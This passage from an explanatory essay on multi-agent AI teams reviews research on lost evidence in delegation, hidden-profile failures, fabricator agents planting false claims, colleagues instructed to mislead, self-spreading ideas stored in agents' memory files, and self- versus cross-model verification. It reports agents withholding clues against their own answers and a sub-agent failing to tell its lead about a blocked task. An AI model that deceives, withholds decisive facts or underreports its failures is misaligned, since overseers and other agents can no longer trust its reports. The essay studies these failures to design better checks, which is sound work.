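In the debates, the errors started with a false passage. A team can also go wrong because of what its agents' reports leave out, even when every agent reports its sources accurately.

Suppose a buyer is considering acquiring CorpX, and a lead agent divides the company's documents between two workers. One worker reads the accounts, which put 2025 revenue at $120 million, and reports that figure. The other reads the loan agreements. A schedule attached to one of them puts 2025 revenue at $95 million, but this worker is looking for unusual loan terms, so it reports only the interest rate, the repayment date and a penalty clause. The lead reads both reports and tells the buyer that CorpX earned $120 million and that the review found no discrepancies.

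Neither worker wrote anything false, and the $95 million figure looks unremarkable to an agent that has not seen the other figure. An agent working alone would have had both figures in its context window and might have noticed the conflict. The lead cannot notice it, however carefully it compares the reports, because they contain only one of the figures.

### Seventy-three planted conflicts

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured how often this happens. They used 11 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, in which agents read folders of company documents and write a report on the risks. In each task, the researchers changed several recurring numbers in some folders but not others, creating 73 conflicts in all. The agents received the ordinary instructions, with no hint of the changes. A report passed if Claude Sonnet 5 judged that it flagged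 the discrepancy and compared the two numbers accurately.

The researchers compared a single agent with two kinds of team. Under optional delegation, the lead agent could read documents itself, hand them to workers, or do both. Under required delegation, up to ten workers at a time read separate parts of the collection, and the lead could not open the documents.

GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under each arrangement, so each arrangement gave 438 chances to catch a conflict. Every round of 11 tasks had the same $59.60 allowance, which covered the lead and all its workers. Agents that had spent too little went back to revise their reports, so average spending stayed between 95 and 102 per cent of the allowance.

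| Share of conflicts | Single agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Lead had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report contained both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the workers found both figures for 301 conflicts but reported both for only 106 (35.2 per cent), so most of the evidence of these conflicts was lost before the lead started to write.

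The fall in detection is weaker evidence than this loss in reporting. The number of conflicts flagged fell from 71 to 58, and Zhang and colleagues found three cases in which the judge had passed a report that compared the wrong numbers. Detection fell by 5.5 percentage points for each of the GPT models but rose by 2 for Haiku. When Haiku worked alone, it found both figures only 21.2 per cent of the time, and requiring it to delegate tripled that rate.

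The single agents did not do well either. They flagged at most a third of the 220 conflicts for which they had both figures in view, so having the evidence in one place is far from enough to ensure that an agent reports a conflict.

### One worker or two

To see whether splitting the evidence mattered, the researchers sorted the 301 pairs by which agents had read them. They then checked how the single agent did on the same conflicts, with the same model and in the same run.

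| Who read the two figures | Conflicts | Flagged under required delegation | Flagged by the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read one each | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

Delegation helped when one worker read both figures and hurt when two workers read one each. The single agent's results are similar in both rows, so the conflicts split between workers were probably not much harder in themselves. The comparison even favours the teams, because it includes only conflicts where the workers found both figures, while the single agent may have missed one.

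Much of the difference arose in the workers' reports. A worker that had read both figures reported both 49.5 per cent of the time. When the figures were split, both reached the lead 26.8 per cent of the time. That is about what would happen if each worker decided independently and included its figure slightly more than half the time:

0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.27

The lead was also more likely to miss a conflict when the two figures came from different workers. It flagged 52 of the 72 conflicts in which one worker had supplied both figures, but only 6 of the 35 in which each figure came from a different worker. A worker that has seen both figures can point out the conflict itself, so the lead doesn't have to find it.

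Chance and the workers' choices determined which row each pair fell in, so Zhang and colleagues suggest a cleaner test that would distribute the same evidence both ways. Required delegation also combined several restrictions, so the benchmark cannot show how much harm came from barring the lead from the documents.

Optional delegation had the highest detection rate with all three models, but for different reasons. The GPT models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and for each GPT model the workers' reports contained both figures for only one conflict in 146, so the reports contributed little to the improvement. Haiku created workers in every run and flagged 30.1 per cent of conflicts, nearly twice its rate when working alone. Haiku's result is better evidence that a team can gain from delegation if the lead may also read the documents and workers' assignments may overlap.

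### Why a careful worker leaves the figure out

An agent cannot tell which facts will matter, because that depends on what another agent has read. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, illustrate the problem with an order for an electrical connector. One agent knows which of two types the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent should put the chance of a match at 50 per cent, whatever it has seen. Both estimates are correct, but sharing them does not show whether the connector matches the order. The agents could settle the question by telling each other which type was ordered and which arrived.

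In a fuller version that added capacity and temperature to the comparison, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the product details gave the right answer in all 60.

Agents can sometimes report only their conclusions when they have independent readings of the same thing, such as three sensors on one machine. Chu and Shen show that a program can then combine the agents' probabilities without losing any information, much as separate findings multiplied the odds in the bus example. But a contradiction exists only between two facts, so when each agent has just one of them, neither agent's conclusion shows it.

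A lead that knows what to compare can ask for it. In a lookup test with little room for messages, one agent had a table and another had a question about a single entry. The team answered 74 of 100 questions when the agent with the table had to choose which entries to send without knowing the question, and all 100 when it saw the question first. The CorpX lead could likewise ask each worker for every revenue figure it had seen. But it would have to suspect a problem with revenue in advance, and buyers commission such reviews partly to find problems they did not expect.

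Workers may leave out their own failures too. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a sub-agent that could not open a World Bank page because of the site's policy on automated visitors. The sub-agent did not tell the lead, which kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle. A report can also include a fact but understate its importance. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a reviewer flags a missing approval, the handover note calls the approval a formality, and the next agent tries to go ahead without it.

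### Decisive facts that only one agent has

Psychologists use *hidden-profile* tasks to study a similar failure in people. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the facts known only to individuals favour the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents choosing where to evacuate. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents can rule out the bridge only by combining these two facts.

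Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this type with Claude models. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, in settings such as hiring, investment or buying property, and then voted. A group succeeded if a majority voted for the option that the combined facts favoured. Each model had 400 trials.

A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85 per cent of trials, and groups of the other models in 17 to 36 per cent. If a two-two tie counts as a failure, four agents voting at random would succeed 5 times in 16, or 31 per cent. Most of these groups therefore gained little or nothing from the facts their members held between them. Anthropic does not report how many failures were ties rather than a false consensus.

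Models from other companies have the same difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on HiddenBench, their set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups averaged 30.1 per cent, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. Human groups also did worse than people who had all the facts, scoring 38.5 per cent after discussion on three of the tasks, compared with 60.4 per cent.

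### More sceptical or more open?

Anthropic argues that no single adjustment to the agents' trust would solve the problem. In a separate test, an agent relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and the weaker models trusted the liar too much. More scepticism should help there but hurt in a hidden-profile task, a trade-off like the earlier one between resistance and receptivity. Anthropic infers this from two different tests and reports no experiment in which it made the agents more sceptical or more open. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can apparently improve at one without getting worse at the other.

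Li, Naito and Shirado did vary the agents' attitudes, using GPT-4.1, an older model, on three tasks:

| Condition | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| No special instruction | 23.3% |
| One of the four agents told to dissent | 49.2% |
| Two told to dissent | 34.2% |
| Three told to dissent | 24.2% |
| All told that their information may differ | 36.7% |
| All told to share everything they know | 46.7% |
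| Every agent made to state all its facts at the start | 96.7% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion each round | 10.0% |

Having one dissenter in a group roughly doubled accuracy, perhaps by delaying agreement until more facts came out. When the researchers told all four agents to be confrontational, no group reached a majority. No change in attitude helped nearly as much as forcing the agents to state their facts. Once the facts were in the discussion, the agents could nearly always work out the answer. The summaries did not help, because an agent can summarise only what others have already said.

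Instructions can affect what agents disclose. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, let each agent show the others at most one of its private clues per round. Groups gained more from discussion when told to answer honestly than when told to value cohesion. Models that reason before answering tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues against it. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared the decisive clues more often but used them less well. A team must both share the decisive clues and use them well, so Mansuri and colleagues estimate its accuracy by multiplying the chance that the shared clues are sufficient by the chance that the team then answers correctly.

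### A true record that misleads

Selective disclosure can make a shared record misleading even if every line is true. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital choosing a supplier of scanners. One supplier passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A note that includes the inspection results but omits the slow response to repair calls favours this supplier.

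Imel and colleagues let groups of agents discuss the HiddenBench tasks freely, then asked a separate copy of the model to decide from the transcript. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, this copy was right 25.6 per cent of the time with the complete transcript, 35.9 per cent with no transcript, and 89.7 per cent when given every fact. The agents had stated only 1.7 per cent of their private facts in full, though that count relied on matching text and may have missed some paraphrases. The tasks' designers also chose shared facts that point to the wrong answer, so an ordinary team's transcript should seldom lead to worse decisions than having none.

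Repetition made the imbalance worse. In scripted discussions where agents stated all their facts, each line of the notes named the agents that had stated it. The reader gave extra weight to lines with several names, even though those agents had only been given the same fact. When the widely shared facts were misleading, removing the names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8 to 97.2 per cent.

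### What a reader cannot check

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) states the underlying limit as a theorem. An agent can be certain of acting correctly only if the same action is right in every situation that fits what it has seen. If two situations look the same to the agent but need different actions, reasoning cannot guarantee that it chooses the right one. A team cannot remove the ambiguity by talking among themselves if no member has seen the missing fact.

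In one of Heng's tests, a model had to identify the current version of a setting that three teams had repeatedly changed and restored. When it could see the whole log, it was right in all 40 tasks. When the last event was hidden, three versions were equally possible, and the model was right in 12 to 17 tasks, depending on how much it reasoned. It was right in 13 of 40 tasks with a verifier added and in 13 of 39 with a vote among five answers. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

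The CorpX team is better placed because its workers have seen both figures. The lead can recover the missing one by asking the workers or, if the system allows it, opening the loan agreement. Rereading the two reports won't help, even if another agent does it. But the lead also needs a reason to look. The model in Heng's test had a sign that it was guessing, because its stated confidence fell from 1.0 to about 0.4. The CorpX lead has a clear revenue figure and no sign that anything is missing.

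Comparing reports two at a time may not be enough either. In another test, Heng had agents decide which terms in several vocabularies meant the same thing. One agent that saw every proposed match left no contradictions in 40 tasks. When separate agents each saw only one pair of vocabularies, contradictions remained in nine tasks. Checking each pair revealed none of these contradictions, because they appeared only when all the matches were combined.

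Making agents state everything is practical when each has a handful of facts, but not when a worker has read hundreds of pages. A team could instead have its workers enter every figure and its source in a shared table, and a program could then list any quantity with two different values. The table would have to keep both values. According to *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026), three of four earlier approaches to conflicting evidence settle the disagreement before the reasoning agent sees it. In the memory-store test, a true claim stored beside a false one gave readers some protection, but they lose that protection if the system deletes the true claim.

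## Planted false claims and how long they last

AI Digest's accounts differ on when the AI Village agents began searching for their mailing list, which makes it hard to tell how long the false belief lasted. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a false claim. They know the truth and when the claim entered, so they can remove its source and measure how much of the belief remains.

These experiments overstate how many agents an honest mistake would persuade, because the false claim comes from a fabricator, an agent instructed to promote it, rather than from a cooperating agent. A fabricator keeps arguing whatever the others say, whereas an honest agent that makes a mistake may hedge, mention the claim only once or change its mind, as some of the misled debaters did. Comparisons within an experiment, such as belief before and after the fabricator leaves, are a better guide to honest errors,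 because the agents that still hold the claim after it leaves are sincere.

### A group that remembers it wrong

Many people remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013, so a false memory that many people share is called the Mandela effect. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can pick up such a memory from a group. They ran 13 models on their benchmark, MANBENCH, which contains 4,838 multiple-choice questions.

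Each model first answered alone, then answered again after reading several colleagues argue for the same wrong answer. The researchers had instructed these colleagues to mislead. In a generic group, the colleagues had no assigned roles. In a role-based group, one stated the wrong answer, another added invented details, a third agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth voiced doubts before giving in.

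In the short-term tests, the model could see the conversation when it answered. In the long-term tests, it saw only a summary presented as its own memory. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | Generic group, conversation in view | Generic group, memory only | Role-based group, conversation in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 3.0 | 31.0 |
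| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5 | 11.3 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3 | 49.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 85.1 | 99.5 |
| Average of all 13 | 50.2 | 38.9 | 57.0 |

The table omits the role-based group with memory only, because the published figures for it contradict each other. Working alone, GPT-5 got 17.6 per cent of the questions wrong. In the group it reportedly lost only 1.7 per cent of its right answers, so its error rate could not have exceeded 19 per cent, but the reported rate is 39.3 per cent. The figures for nine other models conflict in the same way.

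Some answers would have changed even without misleading colleagues, since a model that guesses correctly once may guess wrongly the next time. None of the tests repeated a question without them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Groups did worst on specialised knowledge, where role-based groups overturned 67.5 per cent of right answers, compared with 58.7 per cent for history and events and 39.6 per cent for general knowledge. But the specialised category is mixed and includes tasks such as recommending films and matching brackets. Even on general knowledge, where models working alone were right more than 90 per cent of the time, generic groups overturned 48 per cent of right answers.

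Assigning roles made the group more persuasive for nine of the 13 models. The most damaging role-based group had six members, one for each role plus a second agent that simply agreed. With nine or more members, models made fewer errors than when they answered alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that models distrust such a large group. A model that distrusts the group could benefit from the false claim, because it can rule out the answer everyone is pushing. The researchers added roles in a fixed order, so the test cannot show which role did the most harm.

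### Instructions and training as defences

Xu and colleagues tried two defensive instructions. Under the first, the model had to settle on an answer from its own knowledge before considering other agents' statements, and treat those statements as unverified claims. Under the second, it had to examine the conversation for signs of coordinated persuasion. Against a role-based group, GPT-4o lost 56 per cent of its right answers with neither instruction, 17 per cent with the first and 25 per cent with the second. The second instruction requires the model to presume that a group is trying to influence it, which was true in this test but would be a poor assumption in an honest team.

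The other defence was further training. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 99.5 per cent of its right answers when faced with a misleading role-based group. After training on examples of resistance, it abandoned 18.2 per cent. But it had learned to reject other agents' answers in general, and abandoned 38.5 per cent of its right answers when the other agents argued for them. Adding an equal number of examples in which other agents were helpful reduced the 38.5 per cent to 1.1 per cent, while losses to misleading groups rose only slightly, to 21.5 per cent.

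The 1.1 per cent counts only right answers that the model gave up. It doesn't measure how often helpful colleagues corrected a wrong answer, so the model may only appear to avoid the trade-off between resistance and receptivity that Hussain and Nielbo found with instructions.

### Messages, memories and articles

In MANBENCH, the colleagues' arguments are fixed text. In the write-back experiment by Yu et al., a false claim could circulate among one fabricator and five honest agents. Each agent searched and added to a simulated web of shared articles, read messages from its neighbours, and kept a private note.

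Each claim was about something that does not exist, such as a Xiaomi wristband called Rowan. When asked directly, the ten models accepted at most 9.1 per cent of the claims. After ten rounds, the share of honest agents accepting them averaged 35 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 50 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 94.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

Accepting the wristband claim is understandable, since no model has information about every product and nothing in the simulated web contradicted it. But the four Qwen models also accepted 82 per cent of the claims the researchers classed as impossible, such as the discovery of the largest prime number.

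Claude Opus 5 accepted 47 per cent of false claims when another copy of itself promoted them, but only 10 per cent of a sample of 100 when the promoter was the much smaller Qwen3-8B. An honest agent that mentions a wrong figure in passing doesn't argue for it, so it would probably persuade other agents even less often.

To separate the three channels, the researchers switched them on and off for Qwen3-8B:

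| What the agents could use | Honest agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|
| Articles only | 85.0% |
| Messages only | 27.5% |
| Private memory only | 6.6% |
| Messages and memory | 29.8% |
| Articles and memory | 86.0% |
| Articles and messages | 88.2% |
| All three | 84.4% |

Articles alone had as much effect as all three channels together. They may have had more effect than messages partly because they were longer (200–300 words, compared with at most 30).

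The low figure for memory is weak evidence about how well memory preserves a belief, because each agent's memory started empty and, with the other channels off, the agent never encountered anyone arguing for the claim. A fair test would let agents form the belief from articles and then remove the articles.

In one published example, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 had to judge whether Amazon has a drone division called Project Bindweed. In the first round it found one article, written by the fabricator, and noted in its memory that only one source mentioned the name. In the second round it found another article making the same claim and announced that "two independent sources" confirmed it. Its rule of waiting for a second source was sound, but it made the same error as the third bus agent by not checking where that source got the claim.

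### After the fabricator leaves

In runs with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, Yu and colleagues then removed the fabricator halfway through and let the honest agents finish the remaining rounds. Acceptance of the false claims changed by at most 0.8 percentage points after that, whether the claims were plausible or impossible. Keeping the fabricator active would have added at most 2.6 points.

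However, the false articles stayed online and the honest agents kept searching and publishing, so any new search could return the same claim. The result shows that a belief can outlast its promoter while the promoter's articles remain available, but not that it would last without them.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, report similar persistence in discussions without a shared web. Five agents each saw part of a story in which people moved an object, and had to work out together where it ended up. One agent, the key witness, saw the last move. When everyone was honest, at least three of the other four agents gave the right location in 72.5 per cent of runs. When the witness lied about the last move, the figure fell to 14.2 per cent. Roughly half of the failures ended with a majority for the false location. Honest agents kept spreading the false report after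 the liar had left.

The fall from 72.5 to 14.2 per cent has two causes, because the liar both planted false information and withheld what it had really seen. Some teams may have failed because they lacked that evidence, much as the CorpX team did when a worker left out a revenue figure.

### What gets an idea passed on

The honest agents on the simulated web published supporting articles because the experiment's rules required it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied what makes agents pass on an idea through ordinary conversation. They used an automated search to develop ideas that encouraged their own spread, including a devotion to whales, and gave one to a single agent. That agent met another, which later met a third, and so on. Each agent lost its conversation between meetings and kept only its files.

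In tests where the idea called for a specific action, agents that had written it into a file loaded at the start of every session passed it on successfully 55 per cent of the time. Agents that had saved it elsewhere did so 17 per cent of the time, mostly because they never brought it up. Agents with work to do also spread ideas less than idle ones, often because they continued with a task and failed to mention the idea.

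Most of the ideas focused on memory, consciousness and survival between sessions. Removing these themes made ideas spread somewhat less well on average, but some spread well without them. The themes were also common in ideas that had not been through the search, so they mainly reflect how language models write when asked for something contagious.

Paraphrasing changed the ideas as agents passed them on. One began as a call for AI rights, lost the part about rights, and kept spreading as a custom of treating the next agent they met as real. A correction aimed at the original claim could miss the changed version.

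A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission, and some warned agents persuaded the agent they met to delete the idea. Such a warning would probably help less with honest mistakes, because a wrong bus count does not look like a self-spreading idea. On the simulated web, a general reminder to judge evidence independently cut acceptance only from 84.4 to 79.7 per cent.

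Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". They found several attempts to start such ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no evidence that any had been very successful. An honest mistake doesn't normally come with a request to repeat it, which should limit its spread further. But it can acquire one later, as Heifer's supposed validation did in the AI Village agents' memories.

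### Correcting the article and correcting the memory

Yu and colleagues tried two corrections after the fabricator had gone. In one, they published an article on the simulated web that disputed the claim, and acceptance fell from 84.4 to 57.1 per cent. In the other, the platform told every honest agent directly that the claim was false, and acceptance fell to 27.8 per cent. Neither correction removed the old articles or edited the agents' memories.

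A corrective article reaches only the agents that find it. Each search returned three results, and by then the web could contain up to 30 articles supporting the claim. The direct notice reached every agent. It also stated outright that the claim was false, whereas the prompt for the corrective articles requested only a verdict on whether a post had established the claim. The difference in the two corrections' effects therefore reflects wording as well as delivery.

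It is unclear how many agents would have kept the belief if the platform had deleted every false article. MANBENCH gives a rough indication, because its long-term tests remove the conversation and leave only a memory of it. With generic groups, models lost an average of 50 per cent of their right answers with the conversation in view and 39 per cent with memory alone. Removing the conversation therefore reduced the loss by less than a quarter on average, but almost eliminated it for GPT-5. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the published prompt for writing the memory also tells the writer to argue for the wrong answer, so the model may have been reading a planted memory rather than one it had formed itself.

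Editing a shared article changes what later readers see, but not the notes of agents that have already read it. The AI Village agents, for example, kept their notes about the mailing list after people had corrected them in the chat. Notes can also depend on a false claim without repeating it. If somebody corrects the fleet note from 340 electric buses to 34, an agent whose private memory says only "order 170 chargers" will see no contradiction. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that deleting a source record does not necessarily remove its influence from summaries derived from it.

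A system can trace that influence if it records what each memory is based on. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, link every memory to the ones it supports. When new evidence replaces a memory, their program marks the old one as superseded, then follows its links and flags the conclusions drawn from it for checking. It keeps the old text, which still correctly answers questions about the past. In the bus example, a correction to the fleet note would cause the program to flag the order for chargers.

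On 300 test questions, the full system gave 3 wrong answers and a version that did not follow the links gave 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also supplied the links, so the test does not show that a program could infer them from ordinary notes. Agents cannot be relied on to supply the links either, since the agents using Li and colleagues' memory store gave incomplete accounts of which claims they had used.

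*MemTX* (2026), a similar design, can extend a retraction to summaries and shared copies, but only where the system recorded how they were derived. Its example is a false belief that a customer qualifies for a refund. The program can withdraw the belief and set aside the customer profile built on it. If an agent has already paid the refund, the program can only log the payment as an effect it cannot reverse.

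## A second agent's check compared with an agent's check of its own work

If somebody catches a false claim before other agents use it, the team has nothing to retract. Before the depot planner reads the fleet note, the agent that wrote it can check its figure of 340 electric buses itself or ask a second agent to check it. If nobody checks, the error can spread through the agent's own notes even without a team (self-propagation).

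### The same mistake in someone else's words

A model may overlook its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it doesn't check. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by placing identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, as if the model had just written them. One model, for example, corrected a user who claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same claim appeared in its own answer, it stopped without correcting it.

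Tsui used 2,047 errors, from trivial ones like this to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions, and measured the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model still reached the right answer. If a model does so for 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but for only 28 of the same errors in its own output, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. This figure is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's own output instead of a user's message, not the share of errors the models missed.

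Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, which would reduce a blind spot of 64.5 per cent to about 7 per cent. The word doesn't indicate what is wrong, so the models must already have been able to find the mistake. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the models' training examples, most of which contain no words such as "Wait" or "However" that mark a change of mind. Examples written by reasoning models typically contain dozens of these words. Training a model on 5,306 examples of correction reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

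But the models had not made these errors themselves. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as a user's mistakes. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. A model knows enough to correct 1 + 1 = 3, which it would never write unprompted, but it often lacks the knowledge to correct the mistakes it does make, even when they are attributed to someone else.

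The benchmark also leaves out the notes that an agent reads after a restart. The model receives such a note as input rather than as part of the answer it is writing, so it may treat the note more like another person's claim. An old note could therefore be easier to question than a sentence the agent has just written, unless the note omits the details needed to check it.

### Agents that test their own work

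Recent agents check their work with little prompting, and they can run programs to do it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed ten agents through TerminalBench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. Language models identified when each agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point and graded the result with the official test to see whether the agent's verdict was correct.

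| What happened | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| The agent checked its first complete solution | 99.5% |
| The check found an error, when the solution was wrong | 61.4% |
| The check found no error, when the solution was right | 90.3% |
| The solution was wrong, when the check reported an error | 92.7% |
| The solution was right, when the check found no error | 51.5% |
| The agent repaired an error it had correctly detected | 49.4% |

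Multiplying the detection and repair rates gives the share of wrong solutions that the agents found and fixed:

0.614 × 0.494 ≈ 0.30

The agents' error reports were reliable, but their passes were much less so. A right solution was about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a pass is slightly weaker evidence than the 3-to-1 entries in the bus example. The figures also imply that only about 31 per cent of the first solutions were right, compared with 52 per cent of those that passed. An agent may write "tested, no errors found" in a shared file after a real test and still be wrong nearly half the time.

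Self-checking was still worth doing. On average, the agents' success rates were 25.4 percentage points higher with their final solutions than with their first ones, though this gain includes the effect of everything they did in between. Luo and colleagues also had a stronger model check and repair the first solutions of three smaller models. Training the smaller models on those checks and repairs raised their success rates by 9.7 to 16.9 points. The researchers did not have a second agent review the ten agents' solutions, so their results don't show whether one would have caught more mistakes.

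### What a fresh context changes

The simplest second agent is another copy of the same model that has not seen the conversation that produced the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate whether their own code patches were correct, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The models rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, and 89% to 92% of the time in the original one.

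A copy of an agent that starts with a fresh context isn't influenced by the earlier conversation, but it still has the same knowledge and tends to make the same mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on questions about medical images. Each model judged proposed answers in a fresh context without being told who had written them. The models accepted 71.0 per cent of their own wrong answers.

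All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how plausible its errors were, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors as for another model's. A model that accepted half of the others' errors would therefore accept about 70 to 90 per cent of its own. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because in 79.0 per cent of the cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer matched the error or was compatible with it.

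Asking a narrower question worked better. When the proposed answer and the model's new answer differed, the model described the smallest visible difference between them. A fresh copy then looked for that feature in the image without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule converted its report into a verdict. This procedure withdrew approval from 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers the model had accepted and 12.1 per cent of the right ones. The reviewer had the original image in every version of the test, so access to the source is not enough if the reviewer interprets it the same way the author did.

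### A review by a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a second review by the same model with one by another company's model. The models reviewed 30 texts in Korean written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors. The reviewers worked in new sessions and saw only the text.

| Reviews | Planted errors found, of 150 |
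|---|---|
| One by Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each model | 85 (56.7%) |

After the first Claude review, a second Claude review found eight more errors, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more. The 14-percentage-point gap between the two pairs of reviews is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the gain came from using a different model. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The results from two GPT-5.4 reviews support this. On the 29 texts where both methods worked, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4 per cent of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

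The two models also missed many of the same errors. If they had found errors independently, the mixed pair would have found about

0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent, not 56.7.

The experiment has further weaknesses. Song worked alone and reused same-model reviews from earlier papers. An agent had transcribed those reviews into files, and no original output survives to check them against. Song excluded one run from another condition, in which the model reviewed its work in the original conversation, because 92 per cent of the run's findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of their correct findings.

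Chance also affected how many errors the reviews found. Three rounds of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the round that found 56. However, even the worst mixed pair found 44.7 per cent of the errors, slightly more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

A different model was not always a better reviewer. Song scored each review by combining the share of planted errors it found with the share of its findings that were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0 per cent, compared with 28.6 for Claude reviewing in a new session. The new Claude session outscored every other company's model on code, but all of them outscored it on tutorials. Some of the other models' false alarms, such as claims that a real software feature did not exist, came from gaps in their knowledge. Moving Claude's review of its own work to a new session raised its score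 by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Stronger evidence comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They imagined a system in which one model keeps producing answers until another accepts one. The benefit of the second model is then

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

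If a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and 75 per cent of the answers its reviewer accepts are correct, the gain from review is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the reviewer came from a different model family and smallest when a model reviewed its own answers. Even reviewers from a different family accepted more wrong answers when the two models wrote similar solutions.

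Differences in ability may also explain part of this result. Reviewers from other families judged a mixture of weaker and stronger models, and weaker models make errors that are easier to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of reviewing difficult mathematics, all three reviewers found the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, easier to identify than those of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in the stronger models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble finding its own errors, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's, so errors that a model misses in its own work may be hard for others to find too.

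Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on mathematics and logic than on factual recall. A reviewer can check a finished Sudoku against the rules without being able to solve it, but it can check a recalled fact only if it already knows the fact.

### Nine judges worth two votes

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much a second opinion is worth when reviewers make the same mistakes:

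effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula gives the number of independent reviewers whose average opinion would be as precise as that of the n reviewers. This number is n if the reviewers err independently (r = 0) and 1 if they all make the same errors (r = 1).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven companies. If nine judges are worth exactly two votes, then

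9 / (1 + 8r) = 2, so r = 3.5 / 8 ≈ 0.44

That matches the correlation Kohli measured when the models chose the better of two answers, where r was 0.440 and the panel was worth 1.99 independent votes. In the main test, where the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, r was 0.391 and the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes.

Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With r at 0.44, the limit is 2.3 votes however large the panel. A second reviewer raises the total from 1 to

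2 / 1.44 ≈ 1.4

so it contributes less than half of an independent opinion.

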